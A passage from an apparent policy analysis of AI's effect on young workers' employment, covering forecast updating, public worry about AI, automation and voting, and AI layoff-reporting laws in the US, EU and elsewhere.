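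Politics could also move call-center work between countries. American lawmakers have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and the country's telecommunications regulator has proposed measures to bring calls back to the United States. The Straits Times notes that clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule takes effect. Philippine hiring could then fall, and American hiring recover, without any change in AI.

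Headcount may understate the losses to workers. Revelio Labs followed call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success, software or data, where typical pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, and many of those jobs are exposed to AI too. AI agents could also speed up the decline in jobs. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said they could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

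### How far to change a forecast

A result from one country should usually change a forecast for another only moderately. Chandar recommends adjusting one's existing belief after each study, by more when the study is more convincing. The table does this for a forecaster who starts with a 40 per cent chance that AI will cut young people's employment in exposed jobs by at least a tenth in a particular country by 2030. All the percentages are invented judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

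| Finding in another country | Chance of this finding if the cut is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, wide margins of error | 70% | 90% | 34% |
| No gap, fairly precise, data end before agents spread | 55% | 90% | 29% |
| No gap, precise, recent data, similar country that uses agents heavily | 30% | 90% | 18% |
| Decline, cause disputed | 60% | 40% | 50% |
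| Decline clearly linked to AI, similar country | 70% | 30% | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the first row it is 0.4 × 0.7 divided by (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 34 per cent. The chance of finding no gap is below 100 per cent even when no cut is coming, because interest rates or a weak economy can cause a gap on their own.

The main Norwegian result for people in their twenties belongs in the first row and the Finnish one in the second. No study yet belongs in the third. The American decline fits the fourth row better than the fifth, since part of it may have other causes. A forecaster who starts at 40 per cent and takes the American and Finnish results together goes up to 50 and then down to 38. This is a reasonable response to two studies that disagree, but it doesn't justify more certainty about the forecast.

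The Danish comparison of workplaces should have little effect on forecasts of whether hiring will fall across a whole occupation, because it would not detect a fall that was the same at workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that didn't. It should count for more in forecasts of whether employers who adopt chatbots will dismiss people.

Forecasters should also widen their range when they apply an estimate abroad. If an American study estimated a 20 per cent cut in hiring, a forecast for Germany might range from zero to 30 per cent. The expected fall in employment by a given year would then depend on German turnover. The American and Nordic studies are of little use for the Philippines. Monthly hiring records from its call centres, and the number and size of the contracts that foreign clients renew, would give earlier warning of a decline than any estimate from a rich country.

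## What does the divergence mean for the politics of governing AI?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the studies still disagree. They can adopt labour measures, such as notice of layoffs caused by AI, dismissal rules, retraining, income support, and subsidies for firms that hire young people. They can also regulate AI itself, for example through safety duties for developers, audits, and limits on how far companies may develop the technology. Employment studies matter a good deal for labour measures but much less for rules on AI itself, because the main arguments for those rules concern accidents, misuse and loss of control.

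### Which measures need visible job losses?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before economists had published the main studies of young European workers. The Act treats AI used in employment decisions as high-risk and requires companies to manage the risks and keep records, but Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper point out in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) that it does not explicitly deal with AI's wider effects on jobs. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The governor signed it although no employer in the state had cited AI on an official layoff notice.

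The strictest American proposal doesn't depend on job losses either. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He warns of millions of lost jobs but also argues that human survival is at stake, according to Curi (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*. Local objections to data centres have had more direct success. In the November 2026 midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting the centres, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

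Among labour measures, disclosure rules need the least evidence to justify them because they cost little and are meant to collect evidence. California passed a law on AI-related layoff notices in 2026, although American payroll data showed employment in the most exposed occupations still growing. Measures that take money from employers or the state are harder to pass. New York state senator Michelle Hinchey first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, then dropped it because it was not clear enough where the money would go, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The legislature passed the version that only requires employers to report.

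Retraining is popular, but less so among the people it is meant to help. In the OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, more than 60 per cent of those who did not expect AI to take their job supported more adult training, compared with about 53 per cent of those who did. Someone who fears losing their job next year may care more about income than about a course whose benefits are three years away.

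### Worry without measured losses

Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* reports a 2025 survey in which 75 per cent of adults expected AI to eliminate certain jobs. Among workers, 41 per cent thought AI could do part of their own job, and another 4 per cent thought it could do all of it. Of these 45 per cent, 40 per cent were somewhat concerned about the consequences and 8 per cent very concerned. These concerned workers make up about 22 per cent of all workers, and the very concerned fewer than 4 per cent. Dutch workers became concerned before job losses were measured, but most of that concern is mild.

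Fear of losing work to AI also varies between countries in ways that dismissal law doesn't explain. In the OECD survey, more than half of respondents in Turkey and South Korea thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years, compared with about a fifth in Estonia and Austria, which both have relatively light rules on individual dismissals. Two countries are weak evidence, but if job security reduced fear, one would expect the least worried countries to have stricter rules.

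Surveys in Britain and the United States find similar levels of concern, although the questions differ too much to rank the countries:

- More than two-thirds of British workers worry about the economic impact of AI-driven job losses, according to Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*.
- In a poll of about 2,500 working-class American voters, 73 per cent worried that AI would cost jobs in the country and 62 per cent that it would affect them or people close to them. The poll appears in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned it.
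- Among American workers earning under $50,000 a year, 70 per cent would halt work on AI that threatened large numbers of jobs, according to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026).

The last question doesn't mention cheaper services or new jobs, so it probably overstates support for an actual ban.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no difference in support for regulating AI between occupations or between the political left and right. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. A government therefore cannot infer the demand for regulation from how many of its people work in exposed jobs such as accounting and programming. Nor is there an obvious group of voters whose support a party could win by promising to regulate.

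### Does news of job losses create pressure?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

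Among people who read none of the statements, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign one of the petitions, but about 3 per cent did so when they got the link.

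The effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people a couple of months later, they found no difference between those who had read a statement and those who had not. The American election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have drawn people's attention away from AI.

All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation and redistribution, so the prospect of job losses cannot be the only reason. The results were also similar in the three countries, although Germans have much stronger job protection than Americans. If protection made people indifferent to AI, the pessimistic statement should have had less effect in Germany.

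Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 American adults responded to forecasts that AI able to transform the economy would arrive at different dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

Voters may react more to what they see in their own work than to a national statistic. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched a video of an AI model doing the main task of their occupation. The video affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A Finnish clerk who watches a chatbot answer customers could therefore want limits on AI even if the Finnish register shows no gap.

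### Automation and voting

Robots have been around long enough for researchers to study their effect on elections. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American electoral districts and found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 where workers were more exposed to robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if that exposure had not risen in the years before the election. Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of almost 14 million, a margin of less than one percentage point, so robots could have decided the result without being an important reason for most people's votes.

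Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021). They measured exposure by estimating which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, and how easily robots could do that job, because automation might already have changed people's current jobs. People more exposed on this measure were more likely to support the radical right. The measure includes people such as a young man in a car-making town who never got a factory job, whom a study of layoffs would miss. Automation may therefore affect elections by reducing hiring, even without layoffs.

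People also react before they lose anything. Thomas Kurer found in *The Declining Middle* (2020) that workers in routine jobs turned to right-wing populist parties because they felt they were falling behind others, rather than because they had become poor.

AI may not affect voting the way robots did. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others in which candidates gained less support by promising to protect workers from automation or AI than from offshoring. Robots affected particular industrial towns, whereas office workers live almost everywhere, so AI is less likely to swing a few districts. The robot studies found more support for the radical right, but that need not mean more support for regulating technology, because angry voters may instead choose a party that promises to cut immigration or imports.

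### Do buffers weaken the pressure or organise it?

Labour-market institutions could reduce pressure for regulation by preventing job losses or spreading them over time. If few people in Sweden lose their jobs to AI, a politician who campaigns on the issue there will have a small audience. The OECD survey supports part of this argument. Where the state spends more on social protection, people who fear losing their job to AI are less likely to want higher unemployment benefits or a basic income. However, about 60 per cent of those who fear AI support taxes on robots, and that support is about as high in countries with generous welfare states as in others. Generous benefits may therefore reduce demand for more benefits without reducing demand for restraints on the technology. This is a correlation across 27 countries, and countries with generous welfare states differ from the others in many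 other ways.

Institutions can also provide people whose job is to press for rules. In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, the European Trade Union Confederation calls for EU directives that keep a person in control of AI at work. Dutch works councils have a right to advise before an employer introduces AI. Both can act before a national study finds job losses.

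Unions can be effective without strong job protection, though. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored two of the four workplace AI laws that the state's governor signed on 30 September 2026, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of the two stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. California's unions won these laws before the European Commission had proposed its own.

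Unions and works councils are not well placed to speak for people who were never hired. Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 jobs in one state. If a single insurer dismisses 1,000 people, it must notify the state, a union can call a meeting, and newspapers can interview the staff. If 500 firms each hire two fewer graduates, employment may fall by the same amount, but there is no notice or meeting, and no graduate can tell which job would have been theirs. Since the American gap opened mainly through reduced hiring, it would be hard to organise around even if economists agreed on its cause.

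Unions also have a reason to prefer reduced hiring to layoffs, because it spares their members. Goodger and colleagues expect Europe's high level of collective bargaining to shift the burden in that direction. Unions could thus campaign for rules on AI in existing workplaces while newcomers have no advocate. The European Parliament partly filled that gap in late 2025, when it adopted a report that warned of the loss of entry-level jobs and called on the Commission to propose a law on AI at work.

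### How governments use the studies

In 2026, in reply to a question from Green Party members of parliament, Germany's Labour Ministry said there was no empirical evidence so far that AI systematically made it harder to enter work. It cited German studies that found no significant declines among young employees. The ministry blamed the weak economy and saw no reason for major intervention as long as companies remained willing to train people, according to heise online's *Federal Government*.

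This is a fair summary of the German evidence, but that evidence does not rule out a fall in hiring. The government cited the record 79 per cent of apprentices whose employers kept them on in 2024 as a sign that the training system was holding up, though that figure covers only people who already had a place. The government's condition about companies' willingness to train is easier to test. IG Metall reports a fall in new IT apprenticeship contracts, which suggests that this willingness may already be weakening.

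American lawmakers have mostly responded to uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs by trying to count the losses. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require employers, including federal agencies, to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Hawley supported the bill by citing expert projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). These figures match Dario Amodei's warning, and the forecast seems to have motivated the bill more than any measured loss.

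| Place | Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 951 | Employers must say in layoff notices when AI wholly or substantially caused the cuts | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York | Question on the layoff notice | Asks employers whether AI played a part | In use since 2025 |
| New York | AI Labor Information Act | Larger employers report each year on jobs that AI removed, added or left unfilled | Passed in June, governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto |
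| Connecticut | Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices must cover links to AI | Signed in June |
| United States | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and agencies report AI-related layoffs | In a Senate committee, with a House version introduced in June |
| United States | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | In a Senate committee since September |
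| European Union | Quality Jobs Act | May set rules on AI at work | Commission proposal due at the end of 2026 |

Both federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders expects to chair the Senate committee that deals with labour (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). That committee already has the Hawley and Warner bill. New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota have also considered bills on AI-related layoffs (MultiState, *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*). Minnesota's would give affected workers 90 more days of paid employment and access to retraining.

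Counting AI layoffs has proved difficult. Giella reports that employers across the United States cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in 2026 up to November, or 21 per cent of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Yet no New York employer named AI in the first year of the new question. New York has about 6 per cent of American jobs, so a proportional share of the 2025 figure would have been roughly 3,300 cuts. In a Gallup poll that National Law Review cites, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. Companies may exaggerate AI's role when they speak to investors and play it down on official forms, and an employer often cannot say which of several reasons led to a particular layoff.

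New York's new bill is meant to solve this by asking employers for more detail, including posts left unfilled because of AI. Of these measures, it comes closest to covering what the payroll and register studies found, but employers would still have to judge the cause. Two critics, David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, told National Law Review that the answers would be unreliable. A simpler approach would be to require employers to report each hire's age and occupation, as Nordic employers largely do through the tax system, and let researchers estimate the cause. The California law does not help with unfilled posts. It leaves the state's existing thresholds for layoff notices unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), and an employer that only stops recruiting has no laid-off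 workers to notify.

The EU is moving more slowly, though its plans are broader. The Commission began consulting unions and employers on the Quality Jobs Act in December 2025. AI at work is one of five areas the act may cover, though Angene (2026) notes in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five. Goodger and colleagues criticise the Commission's published plan for concentrating on enforcing existing protections. They want employers to assess the risks before using AI in ways that change jobs, and they want Eurostat to collect quarterly data on AI's effects by occupation, sex and age. Such data would help show whether AI's effects on jobs really differ between European countries.

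### Would divergence make international agreement harder?

Countries don't need an agreement to adopt most labour measures. Finland can subsidise the hiring of graduates whatever Sweden does. Limits on developing AI are different, because a company can build a model in one country and sell it in others. If a country limited its own developers, foreign AI would still affect its labour market.

The invented figures below show how a difference in job losses between two countries could affect a deal to limit the development of more powerful AI. Both would benefit equally from a lower risk of disaster, but only country X has measured job losses that it wants to slow.

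| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of disaster | +4 | +4 |
| Fewer job losses | +3 | 0 |
| Slower economic growth | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +2 | −1 |

Country Y refuses the agreement, although the two countries together would gain from it. X could persuade Y to join by offering benefits worth between 1 and 2, such as access to technology. Y would also join, even with no measured job losses, if it came to rate the risk of disaster at 6 instead of 4. Y may be wrong to count its job losses as zero. If low staff turnover is only delaying them, Y will find out after it has rejected the agreement.

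Agreement on a limit would depend most on the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable models. None of the national studies compared so far covers China, so the differences between the Nordic countries are weak evidence of whether such an agreement is possible. The United States has one of the clearest declines in young people's employment, but its companies would also bear much of the cost of a limit. Finland builds few leading models and would give up less, so it might support a limit even without measured harm.

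Countries fear falling behind whether or not they have found job losses. The EU adopted a strategy in 2025 to speed up the use of AI in industry, and Denmark emphasized workforce competitiveness in its updated AI strategy in 2024, as Goodger and colleagues report. A government that is urging its companies to adopt AI faster will find it awkward to sign an agreement that slows the technology down. Job losses are therefore a weak basis for international limits, especially since they differ between countries, economists dispute their cause, and each government can respond to them at home. A shared risk of disaster gives countries a common interest, and Sanders' call to work with China concerns safety rather than employment.

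### Waiting for evidence or acting before it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for building society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to reform institutions. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. The differences between countries fit their view fairly well. Governments can build resilience without settling what causes those differences, because better unemployment insurance helps a clerk whether AI or a recession eliminated the job.

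Their argument is weaker if organisations can change quickly. Adapting to chatbots took years, but an employer might hand work to AI agents faster than a government can reform its training system. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could leave governments less time to adapt.

Goodger and colleagues argue for acting early, because employers have not yet settled how they will use AI and policy can still steer them towards AI that assists workers. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents would find it expensive to return to a system that helps human staff.

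Lawmaking is also slow. The Commission proposed its directive on platform work, such as food delivery through apps, in December 2021, and the EU gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law. If the Quality Jobs Act takes as long, its rules will take effect around the end of 2031, when a 22-year-old who is looking for work now will be 27.

Acting early on the wrong diagnosis can also do harm. If a government responded to worry about AI by making dismissal harder, it could discourage employers from hiring young people, which is where the losses seem to be. The 39-country study of job adverts gives some reason to expect this. Measures that are easy to reverse, such as reporting requirements and temporary hiring subsidies, are therefore better suited to early action than permanent changes to dismissal law.

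Governments could also pass a measure now and have it take effect only when the data cross a threshold. For example, a hiring subsidy could start when young people's employment in exposed jobs has stayed 10 per cent behind that in other jobs for a year. Larger gaps opened in the United States after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, so this rule would probably have triggered subsidies long before generative AI existed. That would be acceptable for a subsidy, because young people needed work whatever the cause. The same rule would work badly for limits on AI, because a recession could set them off, while a dangerous model that put nobody out of work would not.
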